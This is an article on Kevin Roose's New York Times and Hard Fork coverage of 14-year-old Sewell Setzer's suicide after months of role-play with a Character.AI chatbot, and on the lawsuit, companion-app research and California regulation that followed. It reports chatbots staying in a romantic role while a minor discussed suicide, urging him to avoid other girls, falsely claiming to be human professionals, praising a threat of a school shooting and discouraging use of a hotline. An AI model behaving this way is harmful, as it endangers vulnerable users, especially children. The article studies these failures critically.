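# Kevin Roose's New York Times and Hard Fork coverage of Sewell Setzer's death and Character.AI

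## The death, the newspaper article and the podcast episode

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour.

Sewell Setzer III was a ninth grader from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He was 14. For months he had been talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which people make up characters and role-play with them, and in October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, told the story twice in one week. His column, *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide?* (2024), came out on 23 October, just as the lawsuit was going in. On 25 October he went through the case again on *Hard Fork*, the Times podcast he hosted with Casey Newton, in an episode called *The Elon-ction + Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide?*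 (2024). The journalist Laurie Segall was the guest. (Futurism, a technology news site, has put the death in April, which is wrong.)

### The people and the app

Garcia, a lawyer, was 40 when Roose interviewed her. Barron (2025) revisited the case for The New York Times Magazine in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*. A few months later, in January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

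Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, started Character.AI about three years before the column. By October 2024 it had more than 20 million users. Both founders had returned to Google that August, and Google had licensed the company's technology. Roose called Character.AI the market leader in AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support more than for getting tasks done. Users create most of its characters. One user built the chatbot that Setzer talked to, basing it on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* without permission from HBO or any other rights holder. Setzer called it Dany.

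Newton founded the technology publication Platformer in 2020 and ran it alongside the podcast. Segall is a former CNN correspondent who now heads her own company, Mostly Human Media. In October 2024 she was making a YouTube show, *Dear Tomorrow*, and Garcia was one of the people she interviewed.

*Hard Fork* ended on 18 September 2026. In *What was Hard Fork?* (2026), published the day before, Newton writes that he and Roose pitched a show about crypto in 2021 and launched it in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that they mostly covered AI from then on, including companion chatbots. The two left to start a company, Machine Gods Media, which they own equally, according to *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Its first product is *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show about AI. NPR (2026), the American public radio network,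 announced in September that the show would start in October, with a radio version to follow in early 2027. Platformer remains a separate business. Roose has left the Times and is a contributing writer at The Atlantic. Rachel Cohn, one of the two producers of the Setzer episode, went with them to the new show.

### How Roose and Segall got the story

On the podcast, Roose introduced Segall as a friend and as "the reason that I learned about this lawsuit", and explained that the two had worked "in tandem" and interviewed Garcia together. In his column, he wrote that he had spoken to Garcia earlier that month in Segall's office, where Segall was interviewing her as part of a media tour timed to the filing of the suit. This suggests that Garcia's side had planned the publicity. The column doesn't mention that Segall was Roose's friend or that she had told him about the lawsuit, both of which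 bear on how one judges the reporting.

Roose supplemented the interview by reading a draft of the complaint, excerpts from Setzer's journal and logs of his chats. He said on the podcast that he had also read the police report. He put questions to Character.AI, whose head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, sent a statement of condolence and a list of coming changes. A Google spokesman explained the licensing deal, and Shazeer declined to comment. Roose also used a Character.AI account he had from an earlier column to see whether he could get the same kinds of conversation that Setzer had.

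The column draws on a fair number of documents for a newspaper piece, and some are strong evidence. The chat logs and journal were written at the time, without a lawsuit in mind. But the account of Setzer's life offline (his friends, his moods, what he was like before) comes mostly from his mother, who was about to sue. Roose told readers that she had recounted the story to him, and he quotes no friend, teacher or therapist.

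Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's replies. After Roose contacted the company, it reviewed Setzer's account and told Roose that someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of Dany's more sexual and graphic messages. Roose reported this and added that most of the messages Setzer received were unedited.

### The article

The column has four parts. The first, which has no subheading, is about Setzer. Roose writes that Setzer grew attached to Dany despite knowing it was a language model, and despite a notice above every chat that the characters' words were invented. Setzer wrote to it dozens of times a day. Some of their chats were romantic or sexual, and in others he confided in it as he might in a friend. His grades slipped, he got into trouble at school, and he lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing Fortnite with his friends.

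Doctors had diagnosed Setzer with mild Asperger's syndrome when he was small, but his mother told Roose that he had never had serious behavioural or mental health problems before. After the trouble at school, his parents sent him to a therapist. He went five times and received new diagnoses of anxiety and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a condition marked by severe and persistent irritability. He preferred to discuss his problems with Dany, and in one conversation he told it that he was having thoughts of suicide. Roose reprints part of that exchange, in which the replies discourage the idea, but in Daenerys's voice. This part of the column ends with the last messages and Setzer's death, in which he used his stepfather's gun.

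Roose then turns to the wider companion industry, under the subheading "A cure for loneliness, or a new menace?" He writes that parents were already worried about phones and social media, and that companion apps were a newer, barely regulated product. They often cost about $10 a month, and many were built to simulate a girlfriend or boyfriend. He mentions his own mostly good experience with such apps and the users who had praised them to him, and he calls the claims about their effect on mental health "largely unproven". Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher who studies these apps, told him that they were not inherently dangerous but that there was evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users, and for people going through change, as teenagers often are. In the same section, Roose cautions that adolescent mental health problems "rarely stem from a single cause" and that Setzer's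 story might not be typical of young users.

The third part is about the company. Its subheading quotes Shazeer: "I want to push this technology ahead fast." He went on to say that it was ready for an explosion now, "not in five years, when we solve all the problems". Character.AI had raised $150 million the year before at a valuation of $1 billion, and Ruoti told Roose that the average user spent more than an hour a day on it. Roose thought it looked like an app for the very young. One popular character, a "boy best friend" with a secret crush on the user, had received 176 million messages. Ruoti would not say how many users were under 18. The minimum age in the United States was 13, and the app had no safety features specifically for minors. After Roose asked about this, a spokeswoman promised that the company would add some "imminently".

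The last part, "A mother's quest", covers Garcia and her lawyers and ends with her grief. She had found the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that sues technology companies. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, a former asbestos lawyer, compared releasing the app to releasing asbestos fibres in the streets. Bergman brought in two nonprofits, the Tech Justice Law Project to work on the case and the Center for Humane Technology as technical adviser. Roose keeps some distance from the legal effort. He writes of "a bit of a doom-industrial complex" around AI and social media, and reports that some critics see such suits as a moral panic, a cash grab by lawyers or a simplistic explanation for teenagers' unhappiness. He is warmer about Garcia, who pulled printed chat logs from a folder and argued her case "with lawyerly precision", then played him a slide show of family photographs.

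### The podcast episode

The episode runs for an hour and ten minutes, and about the first half covers Elon Musk's part in the 2024 election. Roose then warns listeners about what is coming, retells the story for Newton, and brings in Segall. The podcast app Metacast has a software-generated transcript with no speaker labels and some badly mangled names, so it is not always clear who is talking. In most of the important passages, the speakers can be identified because they address one another by name or refer to their own reporting.

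The most useful addition is a clip from Segall's interview with Garcia. (Fortune described it a few days later as Roose's interview, but he introduced it on air as Segall's.) Garcia recalls asking her son whom he was texting. He told her at one point that it was "just an AI bot". She asked whether that meant a person online, he said no, and she felt relieved. She assumed the bot was something like the avatars in his games.

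This qualifies Roose's statement in the column that the parents "had no idea he'd fallen for a chatbot". The two accounts can both be true, since Garcia knew there was a bot but not what it had become to him. But a reader of the column could easily think the parents had never heard of it. In fact, Garcia had asked a sensible question, got a truthful answer, and had no reason to find it alarming. Her warnings had been about strangers. She learned what the conversations were like from the police, who read the last of them to her over the phone the day after he died.

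In a second tape, Garcia reads from Setzer's journal. In his column, Roose had quoted an entry in which Setzer wrote that he felt happier and more at peace in his room with Dany. The entry Garcia reads is much bleaker. It is from a few days before his death, after she had taken his phone away over trouble at school. He was upset at losing Dany, and he wrote that the world around him was not the real one.

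Newton asked why a 14-year-old had access to his stepfather's gun, a subject Roose had covered in only a few words in print. Roose answered that the family had thought the gun was out of reach. Newton then cited research that a gun in the home makes an adolescent's suicide three to four times as likely, and said he did not want the conversation about chatbots to gloss over that.

The episode also covers the lawsuit in more detail. The column gives Character.AI as the defendant, but on the podcast Roose explained that Garcia was also suing Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, and that besides damages she wanted the product off the market until it was safe for children. Segall described her own tests of the app, and the hosts replayed an old interview with the head of Nomi, a rival company, about what an AI companion should do when a user talks of self-harm. Near the end, Segall and both hosts gave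 their opinions on how far the chatbot was to blame, which Roose had not done in print.

The article and the podcast differ in at least one place. Roose wrote that Dany, the chatbot, "rarely broke character", meaning that it seldom left its fictional role, as it would have to do to tell a user plainly to get help. On the podcast he said that it never did. The episode's credits list a fact-checker, but speech is less precise than print, so the article is the better guide where the two differ.

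### Two headlines and a changed text

The column has circulated under two headlines. One is "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" The other replaces "A.I." with "a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen", which narrows the question from a whole technology to one product, or even one character. Both were probably in use at once, since the dates don't fit an editor simply replacing the first with the second. The New York Times used the Daenerys version in the reading list for the 25 October episode, although the episode's own title has "A.I.", and its technology newsletter, *Can A.I. be blamed for a teen’s suicide?* (2024), still had the broader wording on 28 October.

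The text changed too. An early copy calls Setzer's mother "Maria L. Garcia" and says she "is expected to file" her lawsuit that week. A photo caption in the same copy calls her "Meghan" and says she has already filed, so the copy seems to have been saved partway through an update. The early wording was public, since Slashdot's *Teen Dies After Intense Bond with Character.AI Chatbot* (2024), a summary from the morning of 23 October, describes Garcia as still planning to sue. The later New York Times text calls her "Megan L. Garcia" and says she "filed a lawsuit this week". It also corrects a misspelling of Targaryen and names Segall's company. These revisions were in place by 28 October at the latest. Roose still cites "a draft of the complaint", wording left over from the first version, a few words after reporting that Garcia had filed it.

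These changes don't affect the substance of the story. Changing "expected to file" to "filed" was a routine update. The name change, however, corrected an error about the column's main source, and newspapers commonly acknowledge such errors in a note at the foot of the page. None of the saved copies, early or late, has such a note, though clipping tools can omit one.

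## Whether the chatbot could be blamed

The meaning of both versions of the headline depends on the word "blamed", which could mean at least four things here: that the chatbot was the only cause of Setzer's death, that it was one of several causes that together made his death more likely, that the company is morally responsible, or that the company is legally liable. Some of these can be true without the others. A company can behave badly without having caused a particular death, and its product can help cause a death for which no court would hold it liable.

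In print, Roose's only conclusion about blame is that the chatbot was not the sole cause of Setzer's death. He gives readers plenty of material for concluding that the app contributed, but he never says so himself. He also reports that Garcia thinks the company was reckless, and he describes a legal theory under which she might win. On *Hard Fork*, he, Newton and Segall directly discussed whether the app contributed, and they criticised the company fairly freely. Nobody on the episode predicted how the lawsuit would go.

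### The case for partial blame

The argument that the app contributed to Setzer's death, and that the company is partly to blame, depends on four premises: that his attachment to Dany crowded out other people, that the chatbot discouraged suicide but stayed in its role, that an interruption would have made him more likely to get help, and that the company could have foreseen the danger. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others.

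*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), the filing that opened the lawsuit, is the main source for how the app crowded out the rest of Setzer's life. According to the complaint, Setzer began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By May or June he had become withdrawn and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. His school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. From late 2023 he paid for a $9.99 monthly subscription with money for vending-machine snacks. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he could not go a day without Dany, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". Garcia (2025) later told a Senate committee that the company kept children engaged by "supplanting the actual human relationships".

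The timing fits his mother's account, but it would also fit a boy who was already lonely and went looking for company. Two of the other bots he talked to were called "Are You Feeling Lonely" and "Therapist", and in his journal he listed "not being lonely" among the things he was grateful for. So by his own account the app was relieving his loneliness in the same months when his mother says it was isolating him. Both could be true, and the relief may be part of why he stopped looking for company elsewhere.

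Roose's account and the complaint also differ on when Setzer was in therapy. Roose places it in early 2024, while the complaint places all five sessions in November and December 2023. If the complaint is right, Setzer saw no therapist in the last two months of his life.

It is easier to show that Dany stayed in role. Roose printed one example, and *Order* (2025), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida that let the lawsuit go ahead, quotes a more revealing chat. In it, the bot encourages Setzer, a 14-year-old, to stay alive but also to avoid potential girlfriends. He promises to keep living for Dany's sake and asks her not to hurt herself either. The bot promises, then asks him to stay faithful and not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women".

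The edited messages complicate the evidence mainly on the question of who steered the chats towards sex, because the replies that Setzer had apparently rewritten were among the more sexual ones. The company didn't say that he had rewritten the exchanges about suicide. Garcia's lawyers wrote that the app marks altered messages with the word "edited" and that, as far as they knew, their screenshots showed original text wherever that word was missing. Where it did appear, they could not tell whether the original had been better or worse.

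The claim that an interruption would have helped has the least evidence to support it. The app's suicide-prevention pop-ups were not yet active when Setzer died, so nobody knows how he would have responded to one. He had already tried a therapist and preferred Dany, and he might well have dismissed a hotline number. A warning to his parents seems more likely to have helped. They had acted on the problems they could see, first by finding the therapist and then by taking his phone, and Garcia alleges that the company never told them he was talking about suicide. They would very likely have acted on a warning, though that is a guess.

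On whether the company could have foreseen the danger, Garcia's lawyers found an awkward document. Before founding Character.AI, Shazeer and De Freitas were among the authors of a Google paper on LaMDA, a chatbot model. The paper warned that people extend social expectations to human-like agents "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". That fits Roose's account of Setzer rather well. (The complaint has it the other way, that he was too immature to understand that Dany wasn't real. His last journal entries give that some support.)

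A company can foresee that users will become attached to a chatbot without foreseeing suicide. But Roose reported that Shazeer had publicly recommended the product for people who were "lonely or depressed", and anyone who offers millions of people a confidant on that basis should expect some to bring up suicide.

### Three answers, and the gun

Near the end of The New York Times episode, Newton asked how persuaded the others were that the relationship with Dany was "an important part" of Setzer's decision to end his life. He was asking about a contributing cause, and there were three different answers, including his own.

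Segall went furthest. She had "absolutely no doubt" that Setzer believed he was leaving the real world to join Dany. She said it was not for her to say that he died exactly because of the app, but she thought he would have had "a much different outcome" had he never come across it. That is a big claim, because it requires imagining ten months of his life without the app. She pointed to the journal and to his mother's description of a sociable boy who loved fishing and travel. The journal is good evidence of what he believed near the end, but much weaker evidence of how he would have fared without the app.

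Roose said he agreed, but his own claim was more cautious. He said Setzer was "really struggling" and might have struggled without Character.AI. People had been messaging him to ask whether fantasy books could have drawn the boy in just as far, and he thought one could debate that all day. But he did say that Dany's reluctance to break character had made it harder for Setzer to get the help he needed. That claim involves imagining a smaller change, in which Setzer still uses the app but something interrupts the role-play. It is easier to defend than Segall's, though it depends on the premise with the least evidence.

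Newton said he could not tell from the outside why any person might have chosen to end their life. He did find "major safety failures", and he said that people building this kind of technology should expect such outcomes. He faulted the company without saying whether its chatbot caused the death. His position requires the least evidence and holds up best, because an app that lets a 14-year-old discuss suicide with a fictional lover, without ever breaking the fiction, is badly made regardless of its effect on Setzer.

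Newton was blunter about the gun, saying that if people wanted to talk about a technology that was killing people, "the technology is guns". The complaint cites a police finding that the family had stored the gun in compliance with Florida law, though this may be as much a sign of a weak law as of a careful family. The case for the gun as a contributing cause is stronger than the case for the chatbot, since in 2024 nobody could cite anything about AI companions comparable to Newton's research on guns in the home.

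The two explanations can both be true, however. A gun within reach makes a crisis more likely to be fatal, and the chatbot, if it mattered, helped bring on the crisis or keep it hidden. But a reader could easily finish the column without thinking about the gun.

### The chats that Roose chose

The two exchanges related to suicide that Roose printed suggest that the chatbot couldn't handle the situation. Garcia's lawyers allege much worse conduct in the complaint. They begin with sexual chats, including one with a character posing as a teacher. They allege that after Setzer mentioned suicide, Dany brought it up "over and over". They also say that in a 2023 conversation, the chatbot disregarded his repeated wish to take his life and made the exchange sexual.

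Other outlets followed the complaint in using verbs that someone who had read only Roose's column would not have chosen. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* attributes the claim to the lawsuit in its headline but still uses the word "pushed". In March 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* reported Garcia's claim that her son would be alive if it weren't for a chatbot "urging" him to take his life.

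ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a conversation from the complaint in which Dany asks Setzer outright whether he has been considering suicide and promises not to hate him for the answer. A counsellor might ask much the same thing, but would then get him help. Setzer replied that he had thought about it but was worried about pain. In the complaint's most damaging line, the chatbot allegedly answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

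That reads as encouragement on its own, but Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, an essay sceptical of the case, quotes more of the reply. Its version words the sentence slightly differently and includes "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" and a lot of narrated sobbing. The complaint by Garcia's lawyers quotes only the sentence that sounds like encouragement.

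Roose left out the exchange, which was fairer to the company than printing only the one sentence. But printing the full reply would have been informative, because a muddled answer to a child talking about suicide is evidence of a bad product, even when nearly all the rest of it is a plea for him to live.

### Three critics

Max Read, who writes the technology newsletter *Read Max*, responded in the week the column came out. His first thought had been about the gun, but he mainly asked how much it mattered that the app was AI. Read wrote that Setzer was struggling with his moods and might have withdrawn even without Character.AI, and he questioned whether Setzer would have been much healthier spending those hours on X, Discord or YouTube. He also pointed out that the bot had not talked Setzer into suicide and had, at least once, tried to talk him out of it. Read wanted the whole "distraction-app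 industry" held to account along with Character.AI, though he wondered whether chatbots might be a separate case, given how obsessed some people become with them.

Some details in the complaint suggest that Setzer wouldn't have been satisfied with just any app. Garcia's lawyers believed that he was paying for no other internet service. They allege that when his mother took his phone in February 2024, he tried to get back to Character.AI on her Kindle and then on her work computer. In his journal from those days, he wrote about missing Dany. And even if another app would have hurt him as badly, Character.AI could still be to blame. If two people each set fire to a house, neither is excused because it would have burned down anyway. Read is right that the bot tried to dissuade him, but this is already part of the case for partial blame. The objection is that Dany did so in character as Daenerys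 and that nothing else happened.

The Freethink essay is right about the cut quotation. Its other argument from the transcripts is that "come home", in the final exchange, was ambiguous. A human might have heard a reference to suicide, but a language model may have processed it as part of the story, an invitation to return to the fictional world. This plausibly explains why the software produced those words. It is less useful as a defence of the company, because Setzer had already talked to the same character about dying together, and what mattered was how he would take the words.

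Freethink also places the case in a line of failed lawsuits, including those over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. The comparison is fair as a warning about how grieving families and reporters can read intent into a text. It is weaker in one respect, because a song is the same for every listener and can't answer a boy who says he wants to die. Freethink partly concedes this, saying that the failure to warn anyone might, "with some legal wit", amount to negligence.

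The objection that draws most on law is Techdirt's *Human Problems*, by the law scholars Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers. They argue that suicide has many causes and that blaming technology distracts from the others, such as poor access to mental health care and guns in the home. They add that negligence law requires a plaintiff to show both that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the conduct was a proximate cause, meaning that its link to the harm is close enough for the law to count. They think a plaintiff might sometimes establish the first, but that most claims like Garcia's fail on the second.

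This is a reasonable forecast of how hard the case would be to prove, but the list of other causes is less convincing. It includes Setzer's anxiety and depression, his withdrawal, his lateness and his lack of sleep. According to Garcia, all of these began or got worse after he started using the app, and he lost sleep because he was using it. If she is right, they are part of how the app harmed him and shouldn't be counted as separate causes. The gun is the only listed cause that is plainly independent of the app.

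They also write that, according to the complaint, Setzer's earlier conversations about suicide "were promptly halted by the system". The original complaint contains no such statement. Garcia instead alleges that the chatbot kept returning to the subject and that the company failed to offer help. The complaint does describe filters that blocked some replies, but those filters caught sexual content in tests that her lawyers ran after Setzer's death.

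### What the courts decided

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs' lawyers had been trying to get around it by arguing that the platforms themselves were defective products. Roose wrote in his column that this argument had not yet worked against social media companies, but might work better against a chatbot company because its own system generates the words.

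Garcia's lawyers based their complaint on that idea. They called Character.AI an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates the content, and argued that a user who makes a character writes at most its opening greeting. To show how little control such users have, they set up a character with instructions never to kiss anyone, but it kissed their tester after a few exchanges. The theory fits Dany's replies well enough, except for those Setzer had apparently rewritten himself.

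When the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, they mainly argued instead that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was not a product. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She also found that Garcia's allegations were sufficient for her claims against Google to proceed, both as the supplier of a component and for aiding and abetting. She cut only one claim from the suit, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

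Her ruling on products was narrower than some headlines implied. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that she treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design, not in the ideas or expressions in the chats. Under strict product liability, as Nick Hafen of BYU Law School notes in The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025), the maker of a defective product is liable for the damage however careful it was. His example of a design defect is the failure to keep underage users out. So to win on strict liability, Garcia would have had to trace her son's death to the way the app worked, not just to what Dany said. Roose had come close to this argument on the podcast when he emphasized that the chatbot wouldn't break character.

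At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would add up to a valid claim, so Conway did not find that the app had caused any harm. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that, as a result, the judge relied on safety concerns raised inside Google in 2021 but could not consider any evidence of what Google had done about them since. Garcia's case could proceed despite the doubts about proximate cause, but she still had to overcome them with evidence.

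Conway had set the trial for November 2026. Barron, who called the suit the first in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death, expected an appeal whichever side won. The case was settled in January 2026, before trial. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of continuing, so the settlement is poor evidence about what caused Setzer's death. It also meant that no jury saw the original text of Dany's edited messages, which Garcia's lawyers believed the company could still retrieve.

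## Loneliness, companionship and the safety of teenagers

A chatbot can make someone less lonely and still be bad for him. He may come to depend on it, as Setzer seems to have done, and it may fail to help when he is in danger. Roose and Newton discussed loneliness and dependence at some length in the spring of 2024, months before they covered Setzer's death. They also touched on what a companion should do in a crisis, and they replayed that exchange in October.

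### Roose's A.I. friends

For a column that spring, Roose spent a month making 18 AI companions on six apps, including Character.AI. He gave the companions names, faces and invented histories with him, and put some in group chats, including one for comments on his clothes and another for gossip. He described the results in the Hard Fork episode *Meet Kevin’s A.I. Friends*, much of which is comedy. Newton spent several minutes teasing a companion called Turing, which could not tell the two hosts apart and stayed supportive when Newton claimed to be turning an orphanage into condos.

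During the experiment, Roose was nervous backstage before a talk and asked his companions for advice. One replied that the audience wanted him to succeed, which he thought was generic, but it made him feel better. By the end he was "conflicted". He said companions might let people practise socialising, much as flight simulators let pilots practise flying, and a few studies had suggested that users felt less anxious and better supported. But he found the idea of them replacing friends dystopian. Newton said a bot could have been very useful to him at 15, when he was terrified to come out. But he worried about people who got only warmth from software and then had to deal with everyone else.

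Roose's experiment was a weak test of what companions do for lonely people, as he more or less said himself. He had a good marriage and plenty of friends, and his difficulty was finding time for them. He did notice that companions he had set up as platonic kept turning romantic, and he wondered whether some companies were steering users that way to keep them paying. Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Nomi, told him it was probably a side effect of training, since a model that learns not to reject a user's advances may drift towards making its own. The same pattern came up in Garcia's lawsuit, in which she accuses Character.AI of causing it on purpose.

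The hosts already knew that teenagers used these apps. Roose had met high school students who said they had AI friends, and Newton mentioned that many of Character.AI's 3.5 million daily visitors were young. They didn't ask in the spring how the apps protected those users, but they spent most of the October conversation on that question.

### Help for the lonely

Shazeer argued that companions could help the "billions of lonely people out there." He also thought the risk was low. Roose explained on The New York Times podcast in October that the founders believed an invented answer could hurt someone in healthcare, while mistakes were fine in friendship. Newton replied that many of the most profound conflicts in people's lives are with their friends.

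Roose had been sceptical of such claims in print. On air he went further and said "we just don't have any evidence" that companions help with loneliness. That was too strong, since he had mentioned some evidence himself in the spring. Maples, the Stanford researcher he quoted in the column, had produced some of it with colleagues. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% of them credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group and relied on what users said about themselves, so it can't show that Replika prevented any deaths. But it does mean that Maples was not opposed to the technology, which gives her warning about depressed and chronically lonely users more weight.

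Her warning is awkward for Shazeer because it covers the people he hoped to help, but the two views are compatible. Someone with nobody to talk to probably has the most to gain from a companion in the short run and is also the most likely to end up relying on it. One of the hosts, apparently Newton, said in October that companions "can and do offer support", including to people with depression, and that this was worth exploring. He worried about giving one to a child who was still learning to socialise and might come to prefer a character that agreed with everything the child said.

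The coverage has only anecdotes about dependence. Roose found users on Character.AI's Reddit forum who called themselves "obsessed" or "addicted", and some who felt abandoned when the app went down. Segall talked to a man there who had wanted company, found himself flirting with a bot, and eventually deleted the app. She suspected that shame was part of the problem for young people too. Such stories are easy to find on a forum of enthusiasts, so they don't show how common dependence is.

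Two sets of experiments published in 2025 provide better evidence, although only for adults. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder) and his colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. One of their studies followed people for a week. This is decent evidence that companions relieve loneliness in the short term, which supports Shazeer's view.

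For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. The voices seemed to help with loneliness at first, but the advantage faded at high levels of use. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, which gives some reason to worry about heavy users such as Setzer. But the trial doesn't show that heavy use made anyone lonelier, because the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT is not a companion app.

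For teenagers, the main evidence comes from surveys. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, which is closer to Setzer's use. Torney (2025), also of Common Sense Media, told a Senate committee that September that children were using these chatbots "at massive scale". Brookings cites another survey in which about 13.1% of American adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice, though that figure covers more than companions. Roose was therefore right to treat Setzer's kind of attachment as more than a curiosity. But parents can't use these surveys to predict whether a companion will help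 or harm a particular child.

### Breaking character

The sharpest disagreement in the coverage is over what an AI companion should do when a user mentions suicide. Newton asked Cardinell about this in the spring. Cardinell said his company, which calls each companion a Nomi, trusted the Nomi to decide, because it could remember past conversations and might be able to tell whether the trouble was stress at work or something worse. He argued that a user in distress doesn't want a scripted reply and would recognise it as "corporate speak". He was fine with a Nomi giving out a helpline number in character, but said that sometimes a friend should just hug you and tell you it will be okay, as he had done for someone in a past relationship.

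Newton thought it "kind of absurd" to care most about staying in character. He pointed out that Cardinell, as a human being, could notice if someone started making a plan and intervene.

Cardinell's argument has some force. One user had told him that they had first disclosed their childhood abuse to a Nomi, and an app that interrupts such a conversation with boilerplate may teach the user not to raise the subject again. But the argument holds only if the model judges such conversations well and comfort is enough when it does. Setzer's companion did try to dissuade him, but it could not sit with him or call his mother.

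The hosts were a little unfair to Cardinell when they replayed part of the interview in October. Newton introduced the clip as an answer about what happens when "a younger user" mentions self-harm, but his original question had been about users in general, and Cardinell had said in the same interview that Nomi was strictly for adults. The clip also ended before Cardinell accepted, in the spring episode of Hard Fork, that there was "a good argument" for showing crisis resources outside the Nomi's reply while the Nomi itself stayed in role, so October's listeners heard only his more extreme position.

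The missing part nearly settles the dispute. An app can show a crisis pop-up without the character saying anything different. Roose said the character should "absolutely break character" and the app should also show a pop-up. Segall asked whether a company in that situation was trying to pull the user further in or get them offline to find help. Newton thought companies neglected the problem because warnings take engineering time that they would rather spend on other features. Nobody on either episode cited research on whether pop-ups or plain speaking lead people to seek help. Still, a pop-up delays a user who doesn't need it by a few seconds, and Cardinell had no real objection to it. Roose's answer seems right for a 14-year-old, though the case for making the character step out of its role is less certain for adults.

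By October 2024, Character.AI had a pop-up meant to appear in response to certain keywords. Roose tried conversations about depression and self-harm on his own account and never saw the pop-up. In Segall's tests, a psychologist bot told her it was a certified mental health professional and a human behind a computer. When she told a "school bully" bot that she was going to bring a gun to school, it first urged her to be careful, then praised her courage.

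These were informal tests by two adults, and neither reported how many conversations they tried, so the tests give no failure rate. But they show that the pop-up could fail on the subject the company built it for. Futurism's reporters found worse shortly after Garcia sued. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the app hosted many bots devoted to suicide, some of which advertised themselves as skilled in prevention. One of them discouraged a tester from contacting a hotline. None of these tests involved Nomi, but they are a good reason not to leave the decision to a character.

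### What the app lacked, and what the company promised

In February 2024, Setzer's main protection was the notice above each chat. The app had no working crisis pop-up, no reminder of how long he had been using it and no parental controls.

After Roose asked for comment, the company promised three changes:

- a notification after an hour on the app
- a new warning telling users that the chatbot was not a real person and that they should treat its words as fiction
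- for minors, a longer list of terms that would trigger the crisis pop-up.

Character.AI also told Segall that it was adding filters for younger users and revising the disclaimer on bots that claimed to be professionals. It had started making some of these changes by the time the podcast came out.

The warning was the least useful of these for someone like Setzer, who by Roose's account already knew that Dany wasn't a person. Newton complained that users learned very little from the words "made up" in the old version, since he made up plenty of things himself when talking to Roose. He thought it would be more accurate to tell users that a language model was predicting replies to keep them opening the app. The hourly notification at least addressed dependence, but users could presumably ignore it.

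The longer list of trigger terms was the most promising change. Setzer had written about suicide in plain words, which a working filter could have caught. It would probably have missed his last messages, which were affectionate and indirect. None of the changes would have alerted his parents. Parental controls were an obvious omission from changes meant for children, particularly as Instagram had just introduced some for its teenage accounts.

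### California's law and the ban on under-18s

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) describes as placing some of the nation's first rules on chatbots. Companies must tell users that the software isn't human, and maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content from reaching them. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also give extra notices and limit sexually explicit content.

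Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to AI companions. In *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, Lima-Strong (2025) judged that he had largely sided with the tech groups that lobbied on the two bills. California regulated how companions behave in a crisis but did little about users' dependence on them. The duties to minors are also hard to apply, because a company that doesn't check ages may not know which users are children.

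Roose and Newton discussed the law that week in Hard Fork's *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics* (2025), along with how to determine users' ages. Under another new California law, AB 1043, parents enter a child's age when they set up a device, and Apple and Google pass that information to their app stores. According to a published summary of the episode, the hosts preferred this to making people upload identity documents.

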